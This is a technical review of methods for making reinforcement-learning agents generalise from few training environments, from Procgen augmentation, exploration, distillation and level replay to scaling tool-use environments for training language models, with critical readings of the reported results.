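The first term is the policy's training objective for that step, with r_t − V(s) as a simple estimate of the advantage. The second penalises distance from the original picture, with γ = 0.01. The search starts at the original picture and takes up to 50 gradient steps, each changing all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the total fastest.

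Suppose the agent jumped with a probability of 0.5 and the jump had an advantage of 2. The first term is then 2·ln 0.5 = −1.39. If the advantage stays fixed, a picture that lowers the probability of jumping to 0.3 reduces the term to −2.41. This reduction of 1.02 is larger than the penalty as long as the squared distance between the pictures is below 102. A squared distance of 102, spread evenly over the 12,288 colour values in a Procgen picture, is a change of about 0.09 in each value. A change of that size could be visible as faint noise if the values run from 0 to 1, but nobody would notice it if they run from 0 to 255.

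PAADA then trains the agent on the altered picture with the original action and reward, so it learns that jumping is still the right action. Like all image augmentation, this assumes that the altered picture shows the same situation as the original. But the designer doesn't have to guess which features are irrelevant, because the search finds whatever pixels the policy depends on most.

Zhang and Guo begin with 50 rounds of plain PPO, since an untrained policy has no useful weaknesses to find. They then replace a randomly chosen half of the transitions in each stretch of play with altered versions. They mix the two because adding the altered stretch after the original one could make successive updates pull the policy in very different directions. Replacing half the transitions generally worked a little better than replacing all of them.

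The paper estimates the advantage as r_t − V(s), where r_t is the reward for a single step and V(s) predicts all the reward still to come. In climber, most steps earn no reward, so this estimate would be negative for nearly every step, including good ones. The altered transitions would then teach the agent to avoid almost everything it had done. Since PAADA generally beat PPO, the code may well use a better estimate than the paper describes.

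PAADA also uses much more computation than PPO when the two are compared after the same number of game steps. It can take 50 gradient steps on a single picture, whereas PPO makes only three passes over each batch on Procgen.

A combined version alters the observations and then mixes them. As Zhang and Guo describe it, this version mixes each stretch of 256 steps with a shuffled copy of itself, so most blends would join two moments of the same level, not two different levels as in mixreg. It also picks between the two actions at random, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ, while mixreg always takes the one with the larger weight.

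### Training on 250 and 125 levels

Zhang and Guo tested these methods with fewer training levels. They trained agents on four Procgen games (starpilot, dodgeball, climber and fruitbot), using a fraction ξ of 500 levels. They set ξ to 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which gives 500, 250 and 125 levels. The scores appear to come from the hard setting.

The paper exists in two versions with different results. In the table of mean normalised returns on the test levels, the first figure in each cell comes from the version with the game-by-game results discussed below, and the second from the other version:

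| Method | 500 levels | 250 levels | 125 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.03 |
| mixreg | 0.37 / 0.33 | 0.21 / 0.24 | 0.08 / 0.09 |
| PAADA, half replaced | 0.31 / 0.28 | 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.06 / 0.09 |
| PAADA with mixing | 0.38 / 0.37 | 0.24 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.09 |

On these averages, mixreg with 250 levels matches PPO with 500 in both versions, so mixing makes up for losing half the levels. With 250 levels, PAADA without mixing falls slightly short of PPO with 500, and PAADA with mixing slightly exceeds it.

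With 125 levels, no method scores close to what PPO scores with 500. In one version, PAADA with mixing leads mixreg by 0.13 to 0.08, and Zhang and Guo stress that its relative advantage grows as levels become scarcer. In the other version, all three methods score 0.09. Scores for the same method and number of levels differ by as much as 0.04 between the versions, so a lead of 0.05 is weak evidence that PAADA with mixing is better.

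The absolute benefit of mixing shrinks with the training set. In the first version, mixreg adds 0.17 to PPO's score with 500 levels, 0.09 with 250 and 0.03 with 125. Wang and colleagues' method can only blend what the training levels contain, so it needs some variety among them.

The match between mixreg on half the levels and PPO on all of them does not hold game by game:

| Game | PPO, 500 levels | mixreg, 250 levels | PAADA with mixing, 250 levels | PAADA with mixing, 125 levels |
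|---|---|---|---|---|
| starpilot | 8.62 | 7.17 | 8.26 | 5.33 |
| dodgeball | 3.47 | 2.46 | 2.89 | 1.76 |
| climber | 4.67 | 4.19 | 5.03 | 3.04 |
| fruitbot | 3.59 | 8.58 | 8.17 | 5.19 |

Mixreg with 250 levels scores below PPO with 500 in three of the four games, and their averages are level only because of fruitbot. Without fruitbot, the mean normalised return is 0.17 for mixreg and 0.21 for PPO. PAADA with mixing does better than mixreg, matching PPO's average of 0.21 over the three games and beating PPO's full-set score in climber.

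Fruitbot is also the only game in which a method trained on 125 levels beats PPO trained on 500. It accounts for more than half of the lead that PAADA with mixing has over mixreg at 125 levels. In dodgeball, the scores with 125 levels are hardly informative, because a policy that cannot see the screen scores 1.5, higher than PPO (1.22), mixreg (1.25) and PAADA (1.44). Only PAADA with mixing did better, and only slightly.

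Zhang and Guo write that all their methods consistently outperform PPO. The one exception on Climber is with 125 levels, where the version of PAADA that replaces every transition scored 2.00 and PPO scored 2.21.

### An unusually weak baseline in fruitbot

PPO's fruitbot score looks too low. *Prioritized Level Replay* has results for the same games on the hard setting with 500 training levels:

| Game | PPO, Zhang and Guo | PPO, *Prioritized Level Replay* | mixreg, Zhang and Guo | mixreg, *Prioritized Level Replay* |
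|---|---|---|---|---|
| starpilot | 8.62 | 5.5 | 10.61 | 6.9 |
| dodgeball | 3.47 | 3.9 | 4.51 | 4.7 |
| climber | 4.67 | 5.3 | 6.34 | 5.7 |
| fruitbot | 3.59 | 11.9 | 17.52 | 14.7 |

In fruitbot, mixreg scored nearly five times as much as PPO in Zhang and Guo's experiment but only about 24% more in the other experiment. Wang and colleagues, who invented mixreg, name fruitbot as a game in which it improved the final score little. If PPO had scored 11.9 in Zhang and Guo's test, its average with 500 levels would have been about 0.27, well above mixreg's 0.21 with 250. The training set-ups differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the claim that mixing makes up for halving the number of levels depends largely on one doubtful PPO score.

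### Other problems with the experiment

Zhang and Guo's ± figures understate the uncertainty in their scores. They measure how much the test score varied over the last 50 training rounds (the last 100 in the other version), and do not clearly include differences between separate runs, which can be far larger. For PPO in fruitbot, the spread over rounds is 0.54, while *Prioritized Level Replay* reports a standard deviation of 4.2 between five runs. The choice of levels adds more uncertainty, because one random set of 125 may be easier or more varied than another. The CoinRun experiment allowed for this by using five training sets of each size.

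The amount of training may also have changed with the number of levels. According to the paper, the agents collect one stretch of 256 steps per training level in each round, which makes 128,000 steps per round with 500 levels and 32,000 with 125. After 2,000 rounds, the agents with the most levels would have played 256 million steps and those with the fewest 64 million. Part of the fall in scores would then come from less practice and smaller batches.

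This problem may lie only in how the paper describes the experiment. The paper gives the total length of training as 3,054 rounds, and Cobbe and colleagues' standard 200 million steps take 3,052 rounds in batches of 65,536. The near match suggests that Zhang and Guo used the usual batch size for every training set, in which case all the agents had the same amount of practice.

The description of the test levels is inconsistent too. Zhang and Guo write in the same sentence that they do not limit the test levels and that they use 500. They also state that a Procgen game can generate at most 500 levels. If 500 were the maximum, agents with ξ = 1 would have trained on every test level, and those with ξ = 0.25 on a quarter of them. Part of the drop in scores would then come from agents having seen fewer of the test levels in training.

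But Procgen has no such maximum, and Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on far more than 500 levels per game. The scores also suggest that the agents were tested on new levels. With 500 training levels, PPO's dodgeball and climber scores are slightly lower than those in *Prioritized Level Replay*, which tested on unseen levels. Agents tested on their training levels would normally score much higher.

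Zhang and Guo also changed the mixing distribution for their own method as the training set shrank, from Beta(0.2, 0.2) with 500 levels to Beta(0.2, 0.5) with 250 and Beta(0.2, 1) with 125. They list no such change for mixreg. The adjustment probably matters less than it seems to, because it mostly shifts weight from each observation to its partner, which comes from the same stretch of play. In all three settings, the observation with less weight contributes more than 10% in between 33% and 39% of blends. Still, a method tuned separately for each number of levels has an advantage over one that is not.

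### How steep the fall is

When the training set shrinks from 500 levels to 125, PPO's normalised score drops by three quarters in one version and by more in the other. Other experiments with small training sets mostly found smaller declines. In CoinRun, a slightly larger cut, from 500 levels to 100, lowered IMPALA-CNN's score on new levels by about 45%, when scores are rescaled so that a blind policy's score of roughly 50% counts as zero.

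On starpilot, halving the training set from 200 levels to 100 lowered PPO's score by 11% in Laskin and colleagues' tests on the easy setting. In Zhang and Guo's tests, halving it from 500 to 250 lowered the score by 27%, and halving it again lowered it by another 41%. Hard levels may need larger training sets, which could explain some of the difference. Laskin and colleagues' bigfish score more than halved when they went from 200 levels to 100, so a decline as steep as Zhang and Guo's is possible. It is still steep enough that a change in the amount of training could plausibly explain part of it.

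Zhang and Guo also plot training performance only for 500 levels, so it is unclear whether agents trained on 125 levels mastered them and failed to generalise, or never learned to play them well.

### Later work

No one seems to have published a replication of the experiment with 500, 250 and 125 levels. Zhang and Guo presented the method as a poster at a workshop on decision awareness in reinforcement learning. The closest independent evidence is Wang and colleagues' earlier curves, which support the claim that mixing reduces the number of levels needed but don't cover PAADA.

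Lee and Hwang (2025) present a later method of adversarial alteration in *Fourier Guided Adaptive Adversarial Augmentation for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*. They split each picture into waves of different frequencies and change the strength of the waves, which mostly affects colour and texture. They leave the waves' positions alone to preserve shapes, so an alteration is less likely to hide something the agent needs. They report more robust agents in unseen environments on Procgen and a set of simulated robotics tasks.

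The computing time required may be one reason why nobody has repeated the comparison. With four runs for each method, game and number of levels, it would take about 4,600 GPU-hours on the hard setting at the speeds Cobbe and colleagues reported, not counting PAADA's extra gradient steps. The easy setting would need fewer than 600.

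## Getting more out of the few levels available

Augmentation and mixing alter observations after the agent has collected them. An agent can also collect different observations from the same levels, practise some levels more than others, or pass what it has learned to a new network. Researchers can generate extra experience if they have a model of how the environment works. Most of the methods below train on 200 levels, and one needs only a single environment.

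### Exploring more of each level

An agent that has found a good route through a training level soon stops visiting the rest of it. In a new level, one wrong move can then leave it in a situation unlike any it has practised. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrates the problem on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent always starts training in one corner, four steps from the goal, and is tested from another corner, eight steps from the goal. It stores a separate value Q(s, a) for each action in each cell, so misleading images can't be the cause.

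Agents that explored by taking occasional random actions learned the best training route but often did badly from the new corner. Other agents added a bonus to the value of any action they had rarely tried in the current cell, which is the same kind of rule UCB-DrAC uses to choose augmentations. These agents learned the training route just as well, and over 100 runs they reliably found the best route from the new corner too. The single training environment was therefore enough to prepare an agent for the test, provided the agent explored it thoroughly.

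Counting visits is impractical in Procgen, where nearly every picture differs a little from the ones before. Jiang and colleagues' method, EDE (exploration via distributional ensemble), instead measures how much several predictions disagree. Each of the network's several output heads predicts a range of returns for every action, from poor outcomes to good ones. Suppose two heads both predict 4 for a poor outcome and 8 for a good one. The return is uncertain, but the heads agree, so trying the action again would probably teach the agent little. If one head predicts 2 and 6 and the other predicts 6 and 10, the average prediction is the same, but the disagreement suggests the agent needs more experience of that action.

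EDE is an exploration method whose network has several heads, each predicting the possible returns of an action. It calculates the variance between the heads' predictions for each outcome and averages the results. It then adds a multiple of the square root of that average to the action's expected return, and picks the action with the highest total. The variance between heads estimates the uncertainty that exploring can reduce. Exploring can't remove the uncertainty that arises when similar-looking opening screens have different values in different levels. Two exploration methods that count both kinds together did worse on Procgen than DQN, the standard value-learning algorithm they build on.

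Jiang and colleagues tested EDE on Procgen's easy setting, with five runs per game. Its median score on the test levels was nearly three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it extends. It also had a higher median than IDAAC, though the two had similar averages. Some of this gain probably comes from faster learning in general, because EDE also helped in Crafter, a survival game that has no shortage of training worlds because it builds a new one for every episode. EDE scored 11.7% there, while a comparable algorithm without it scored 4.3%.

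Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, use exploration during the test itself. They first trained agents purely to explore, with a reward at each step of

log ‖s_t − s_near‖,

where s_t is a shrunken copy of the current picture and s_near is one of the most similar pictures from earlier in the episode. The agent therefore earns more by reaching places that look new. In one example maze, it visited every reachable square but avoided the goal, because reaching the goal would have ended the episode.

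After training on 200 levels, these agents had much smaller generalisation gaps than agents trained to seek the game's own reward:

| Game | Gap, exploring agents | Gap, reward-seeking agents |
|---|---|---|
| maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The two columns measure different rewards, so they are not strictly comparable. But the exploring agents scored close to the maximum on their training levels, so their small gaps can't be explained by poor play there. Zisselman and colleagues argue that exploration is harder to memorise because it is more varied than reward-seeking. In mazes, exploration may also generalise better because following one wall works well in almost any maze, while the direct route to the goal changes each time.

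An agent can still memorise its training levels when details are hidden from it. Zisselman and colleagues trained an agent with a memory on 128 mazes whose walls and goal were invisible. It solved 85% of them, presumably by bumping into walls until it could identify the maze. In new mazes, it did about as badly as an agent moving at random.

The full method, ExpGen, combines an exploring agent with an ensemble of reward-seeking agents. In a new level, it takes the ensemble's action when the members agree and the exploring agent's when they don't. LEEP also responds to disagreement, but by acting more randomly, which explores the level less efficiently.

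With 200 training levels, ExpGen solved 83% of unseen maze levels, compared with 66% for the best earlier method. In heist it solved 74%, for a return of 7.4, more than twice IDAAC's. So 200 levels are enough for fairly good play in heist, which the earlier results gave little reason to expect. However, a wrong turn in maze or heist only wastes time, and exploring would be riskier in a game where mistakes are fatal.

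### Distilling several students from one agent

Policy distillation trains a new network, the student, to copy the outputs of a trained agent, the teacher. The student sometimes plays new levels better than its teacher. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) examines how many students to train and which states to train them on. Each student starts from different random weights and learns to match the teacher on a fixed set of states. At test time, the agent uses the average of the students' outputs.

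They proved a bound for environments related by a symmetry such as rotation, where the best action stays the same when the whole scene rotates. With N students, the return falls short of the best possible by at most

K·(κ·C₁ + C₂/√N)

with high probability, where K, C₁ and C₂ depend on the task and the networks. To find κ, take the test rotation that is furthest from any training rotation and measure the difference between it and the nearest one. More students reduce only the second term, so they can't make up for poor coverage of the possible rotations.

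The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, smooth dynamics and rewards, and a teacher that plays perfectly in every training environment. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that even then, the bound could be too large to be informative. They therefore tested the two recommendations they drew from it, to use more students and more varied states.

The first test used a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target, with its shoulder somewhere on a circle around the target. The training positions were evenly spaced, and the test positions could be anywhere on the circle. With k training positions, κ works out at 2·sin(90°/k). The test scores are averages over 20 runs:

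| Training positions | Students | κ | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.39 | 1.11 |

Every version scored about 1.17 in training. Averaging 100 students helped considerably, but doubling the number of training positions helped more, even with one student.

The second test used Four Rooms, a grid world in which the doorways, starting position and goal vary. It has no obvious symmetry and breaks most of the proof's assumptions. After training on 200 layouts for 8 million steps, the teacher reached the goal in 92% of those layouts and 74% of unseen ones. Weltevrede and colleagues compared three collections of 500,000 states, all from the training layouts. The first came from the teacher's normal play, and the second from its play after up to 50 steps of exploration. The third was an equal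 mix of states visited by the teacher and by an exploring agent.

Students trained on the two more varied collections did better in new layouts, and ten students did better than one on every collection. On one collection, a single student succeeded in 72% of new layouts and ten together in 84%. The single student was no better than its teacher, so the improvement there came from averaging. Gathering the states that followed exploration added about 12% to the steps needed to train the teacher. Each student took about ten minutes to train, compared with two hours for the teacher.

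The teacher had already trained with extra exploration, so the experiment doesn't show how much students of an ordinary PPO agent would gain. The labels matter as well as the states. Students that copied the recorded actions in the mixed collection did badly, because half of those actions came from the exploring agent, which never reached the goal.

### Choosing which level to replay

An agent learns little from a level it has mastered, or from one so hard that it never earns a reward. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) keeps the training levels the same but plays the most useful ones more often. One way to judge usefulness is by the errors in the agent's value predictions. The error at step t is

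δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward and γ is the discount factor. Errors are small in a mastered level, where the agent correctly expects to succeed, and in a hopeless one, where it correctly expects to fail. They are larger in levels where its results are still changing, although they can also be large where the outcome is partly down to chance.

PLR sometimes plays a level it hasn't tried before. Otherwise, as Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, describe it, PLR replays level l with probability

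(1 − ρ)·P_S(l) + ρ·P_C(l).

P_S favours levels with high scores. P_C favours levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time, because their scores may be out of date. If ρ, the weight on P_C, is 0.1, a level with a 5% chance under P_S and a 20% chance under P_C has an overall chance of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%.

In the original tests on 200 easy levels of each Procgen game, PLR scored about 28% higher than ordinary PPO on unseen levels, almost the same gain as UCB-DrAC. Combining the two methods raised the gain to 76%, more than the sum of their separate gains. They seem to complement each other, perhaps because UCB-DrAC changes the images while PLR changes the choice of levels.

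### Practising inside a learned model

All the methods described so far need a simulator in which the agent can play. Güzel and colleagues instead start from recordings, with a million steps per game from 200 Procgen levels. The recordings come from expert agents, half-trained agents and agents acting at random.

The method, IMAC, uses the recordings to train a world model, a network that predicts the next picture from the last four pictures and actions. A second network predicts rewards and when the episode ends. The agent then practises inside the model. Each imagined episode starts from a recorded picture and lasts 5 to 22 steps, and PLR chooses which starting pictures and episode lengths to repeat.

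The table gives average returns on unseen levels over three runs. The first column of scores shows the best of six methods that learn directly from the recordings:

| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random choice of episodes | IMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| coinrun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
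| caveflyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

IMAC beats the best method without a world model by 17% to 47%. (The paper's text gives a 35% gain in maze, but the scores work out at 25%.) When the imagined episodes are chosen at random, using a world model works little or no better than the methods without one. Nearly all of IMAC's advantage therefore depends on choosing which imagined episodes to practise.

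The scores are still low. Ordinary PPO scored 8.5 in coinrun when it could play 200 easy levels directly, and IMAC's heist score is below that of a blind policy. IMAC is mainly useful when no simulator is available. It also can't generate much that the recordings lack, because every episode starts in one of the 200 recorded levels. Training the world model took about ten hours on one graphics card, and each agent took another four days.

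### Creating nearby environments from known physics

Chapman and colleagues' context sample enhancement (CSE) generates new experience from equations instead of a learned model. It needs only one training context, such as a pendulum with a particular mass and length, but it also needs the derivatives of the dynamics and rewards, which show how a small change in the context would change each step.

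Suppose the agent takes an action in context c₀, reaches state s′ and receives reward r. For a nearby context c = c₀ + Δc, CSE replaces these with

s̃′ = s′ + (∂T/∂c)·Δc

r̃ = r + (∂R/∂c)·Δc + (∂R/∂s′)·(∂T/∂c)·Δc,

where the function T gives the next state and R gives the reward. The reward has two corrections because the context can affect it directly or by changing where the agent ends up. The agent receives the context as an input, so it can learn from the altered step as if it had happened in context c.

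In a one-dimensional version of the paper's simplest test, the next state is s + a + c and the reward is s′·c. With s = 1, a = 0.2 and c₀ = 0.5, the agent reaches 1.7 and earns a reward of 0.85. For a context shifted by Δc = 0.1, CSE estimates a next state of 1.8 and a reward of 0.85 + 0.17 + 0.05 = 1.07. The true reward in that context is 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08, so the error is 0.01, or (Δc)².

Chapman and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and sufficiently smooth dynamics and rewards, the error in the predicted value of an action is likewise at most a constant times ‖c − c₀‖². Halving the distance between c and c₀ therefore cuts the limit on the error to a quarter. They confirmed this pattern in a small grid world where they could calculate the values exactly. The proof also requires the agent to discount future rewards heavily, so it probably doesn't cover most of their control experiments,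 which use a discount factor of 0.99.

Those experiments compared CSE with training only in the original context and with training in many real contexts near it. CSE and the nearby-context training both changed the context by a distance of 0.1. CSE often did about as well as training in the real nearby contexts, and both usually beat training in one context. In a pendulum task, CSE did much better than training in the real nearby contexts when holding the target position required a large force.

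The results were less consistent far from the training context. A simulated cheetah trained to run at a speed of 2 did best with plain single-context training when the target speed rose above 2.6. Plain training also did best with heavy pendulums and with changed gravity in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. Training on real nearby contexts didn't help in those cases either, so the problem was probably the narrow range of training contexts rather than errors in CSE's approximation. None of the comparisons included training on a wide range of contexts, so they show only that CSE can often replace a cluster of similar environments.

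### What each method needs

| Method | Training environments | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EDE | 200 levels (standard easy setting) | A simulator, and extra computation for several prediction heads |
| ExpGen | 200 levels | A simulator, several trained agents, and a game where exploring is fairly safe |
| Distilled students | 200 layouts in Four Rooms | A good teacher, and extra play in the training layouts for more varied states |
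| PLR | 200 levels | A simulator that can reload a chosen level |
| IMAC | 200 recorded levels | Varied recordings and several days of computing, but no simulator |
| CSE | One context | Known derivatives, predictable dynamics and a context the agent can observe |

CSE needs the fewest environments but makes the strongest assumptions. It can't be used on Procgen seeds, which lack the smoothness it relies on. EDE, ExpGen and distillation don't need such knowledge of the game, so they are easier to apply wherever the agent can keep playing its training levels. Except in the robot-arm test, the comparisons use only one training-set size, so they don't show how many extra levels would give the same improvement as each method.

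### Dangerous failures after training on few environments

An agent with a better average score can still make serious mistakes. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) counted catastrophes separately from ordinary failures. Their first test used 5 × 5 grids, each with a goal and one square of lava. Stepping into the lava counted as a catastrophe, and running out of time counted as an acceptable failure.

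After training on 1,000 grids that all contained lava, DQN agents still failed to recognise it in new layouts and stepped into it. Averaging the predictions of nine separately trained networks reduced the number of these failures. So did adding a blocker, a separate network that learned which moves led straight into lava and rejected them. But with more than 100 training grids, agents with the blocker solved fewer new grids than plain DQN agents, possibly because it also rejected safe moves.

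These methods did not work as well in CoinRun. Kenton and colleagues simplified the game so that lava was the only hazard, then trained five PPO agents on each of four sets, with 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. Neither a majority vote among the five agents nor an average of their policies significantly reduced deaths on new levels, and dropout did worse than plain PPO. They suspect the methods did less well because of the delay between a mistake and its result. In the grids, the fatal move comes one step before the catastrophe, whereas in CoinRun the agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, with no way to avoid it once in the air.

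This is a concern for methods such as ExpGen, which explore when their agents disagree. ExpGen's exploring agent learns to avoid ending the episode, which should give some protection. But it also has to recognise dangers in new levels, and its generalisation gap is small only on average, so it could still make occasional fatal mistakes.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether an agent could call for human help before a catastrophe. They combined the average of the five agents' value predictions with the disagreement between them, then tested the warnings on 1,000 new levels. For agents trained on ten levels, including the disagreement made it easier to predict a death on the next step. It helped less with deaths up to ten steps ahead and for agents trained on 25 levels. A warning one step ahead is too late for an agent already falling towards the lava, and earlier warnings, which might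 leave time to act, were less reliable.

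## The number of environments in reinforcement learning of language models

The agents in the game studies began with random weights, so everything they knew about a game came from their training levels. A language model has learned from a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, and can often solve some of the training problems from the start. A small set of environments therefore doesn't have to teach it everything it will need for new ones.

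The environments are also larger units than game levels. Each is either a problem generator with its checker, as in RLVE, or a database with tools for reading and changing it. One problem generator can produce unlimited different problems, so it is closer to a whole Procgen game than to a single level.

Most of these studies train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the checker gives each answer a reward r. The advantage of answer i is

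A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

where the mean and the standard deviation cover all the answers to that problem. GRPO puts these advantages into PPO's clipped objective, so it needs no value function. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. An environment with unlimited problems can therefore still run out of useful ones.

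### From one problem generator to 256

Zeng and colleagues wrote the 400 environments of RLVE by hand and gave each one an adjustable difficulty. In the sorting environment, for example, a higher level means a longer list. Each environment starts at its easiest level and adds the next one once the model gets at least 90% of its answers right at the hardest level in use, over at least 128 attempts. Problems are drawn from the four hardest levels reached so far.

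The adjustment matters because a fixed difficulty soon stops suiting the model. When the researchers trained a model on a single environment restricted to its two easiest levels, the model mastered them and stopped learning. With a fixed range of 0 to 100, most problems were too hard for it to learn from. In joint training on 256 environments, the highest level reached after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12, so no single range would have suited them all.

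To measure the effect of the number of environments, Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments at random for testing and drew 256 at random from the rest for training. Within the 256, they defined sets of 1, 4 and 16, each contained in the next. In the single environment, the model multiplies two integers. The set of four adds division, sorting and a number game, and the set of 16 adds problems such as finding shortest paths and satisfying logical formulas.

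They trained four models on each set under the same conditions. One was a base model with 7 billion parameters, and the others were reasoning models with 1.5 billion, two of which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The test had 2,500 problems, 50 from each held-out environment. All four models were more accurate on these problems after training on larger sets. The paper plots the accuracies without listing them, so it is hard to tell exactly how much each increase in set size helped. With one answer per problem, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1 point from chance alone.

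The main strength of this experiment is that it keeps the amount of training the same however many environments are used. Each training step uses 128 problems, so 400 steps use about 51,000. With one environment, all of these are multiplication problems, while with 256 environments, an average of 200 come from each. Even an endless supply of new multiplication problems evidently doesn't make up for a lack of other kinds.

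However, the experiment used only one set of environments of each size, whereas the CoinRun experiment used five. The smaller sets also don't look like random samples, because they begin with the simplest operations. Many of the test environments involve graphs, puzzles or counting arrangements, and a single graph environment might have prepared the models better than multiplication did. Some of the improvement between 1 and 16 environments may therefore come from the choice of environments rather than their number.

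The same team wrote both the training and test environments, and some of them are closely related. Judging by their names, the held-out environments include a version of the Countdown number puzzle, a Skyscraper puzzle and a task of sorting with two stacks. The set of 256 training environments contains another version of Countdown, another Skyscraper puzzle and a task of sorting with one stack, none of which is in the set of 16. The held-out environments are a fair test of generalisation within one family of environments, much like new levels from the same game generator, but they are weaker evidence of generalisation to unrelated problems.

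Zeng and colleagues also tested on six outside benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic. They started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems. Training it on all 400 environments for another 1,100 GPU-hours raised its average score by 3.37 points, while 3,600 more GPU-hours on the original problems raised it by 0.49. In a second comparison, starting from a model with no earlier reinforcement learning, training on the 400 environments led to a score about 2 points higher than training on 103,000 mathematics problems. The training clearly helps with problems that the team didn't write. But these tests compare RLVE with other collections, so they don't show whether 100 of its environments would have done as well as 400.

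### Environments made of tools and databases

In a tool-use environment, the agent might look up a flight booking, check the airline's rules and change the seat, and the change stays in the database. Language models can now write such environments, including their tools and tests, from a description, which makes large collections affordable. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of about one dollar per environment.

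*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Renmin University and ByteDance, reports the longest curve of test scores against number of training environments. The team used data collected from the web to build 1,978 environments with nearly 20,000 tools, then compared training on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978. The average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. The largest gains came between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, with smaller gains after that.

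Half of the overall rise comes from one test, web search, where the score went from 7% to 47%. The other three tests (working with a Postgres database, using tools over several turns and serving airline customers) improved by about 13 points on average.

The starting point of 18.4% is the average score of the untrained model, Qwen3-8B. The final agent first learned to imitate 40,000 recorded solutions from a stronger model (supervised training), then went through reinforcement learning on about 5,000 tasks. The difference between zero environments and any other number therefore includes the benefit of being trained at all. Comparisons from 10 environments upwards avoid this problem, but the account of the experiment gives only the number of environments at each point, not the number of tasks or recordings. If those also grew, part of the improvement could come from having more data.

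Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a much narrower range in *EnvFactory*. They built 85 environments and compared the full set with random subsets of 50 and 75, using Qwen3 models of three sizes. For all three sizes, scores on a test of multi-turn tool use rose with the number of environments. The step from 50 to 75 helped more than the step from 75 to 85, which Xu and colleagues describe as diminishing returns, but the first step adds 25 environments and the second only 10. The first step would give about three times the gain of the second even if scores rose by the same amount with each equal percentage increase in environments, so the result is no evidence that the curve is flattening.

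Song and colleagues plotted scores against the number of environments only for supervised training. Qwen3-4B improved most between 0 and 20 environments, and more slowly from 20 to the full 140. They drew the smaller sets from one pool of about 9,000 recorded solutions, so a model trained on fewer environments also trained on fewer solutions. At the average of 64 solutions per environment, 20 environments would supply only about 1,300.

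Supervised training also makes up a large part of the EnvFactory results. These are the scores on the multi-turn test, as percentages:

| Model | Untrained | Reinforcement learning only | Supervised training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.8 | 18.3 | 23.3 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.5 | 41.4 | 44.3 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.3 | 44.4 | 46.5 | 49.0 |

Supervised training alone accounts for more than half of the total improvement at every size. A curve for models trained both ways therefore largely measures how well they generalise from imitating a teacher. Of these studies, only RLVE varies the number of environments in reinforcement learning alone.

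The number of environments is a poor guide when comparing one collection with another. Xu and colleagues tested models trained on three collections and averaged their scores over four benchmarks:

| Collection | Environments | Training tasks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| Agent World Model | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5 | 28.7 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
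| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8 | 33.4 |

The smallest collection gave the best averages and the largest gave the worst, leaving the 8-billion-parameter model slightly below its untrained score. The collections also differ in task quality and in how their developers trained the models, so this doesn't mean that extra environments do harm. EnvFactory's lead over EnvScaler is only about a point, and EnvScaler did better with Qwen3-8B on the multi-turn test (51.9% to 49.0%).

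Some gains come from choosing better tasks instead of adding environments. In *Agent-World*, a diagnostic program examines the agent's failures, identifies the environments where it is weakest and writes new tasks for them. This resembles replaying the most useful levels of a game. After two rounds, the score of the larger agent, which has 14 billion parameters, rose from 29.5% to 38.1% on the Postgres test. A model already trained on EnvScaler's environments improved from 9.5% to 15.1%. However, each round also adds training, and *Agent-World* did not compare these results with the same amount of training on untargeted tasks.

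### Similar and dissimilar environments

If a model learns only about the particular systems it trains on, training environments should help most when they resemble the test environments. To test this, Song and colleagues compared written descriptions of each training environment's topic and tools with those of the test environments. They then trained Qwen3-4B on the most similar half, the least similar half or a random half of the training environments.

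Models trained on the similar and dissimilar halves performed about the same, and both clearly beat the untrained model, which scored 25.4%. The model trained on the full set scored 34.9%. Song and colleagues conclude that the model learns general ways of solving problems with tools. That would help anyone who can't predict what an agent will face, but the test used only supervised training, so reinforcement learning might not give the same result.

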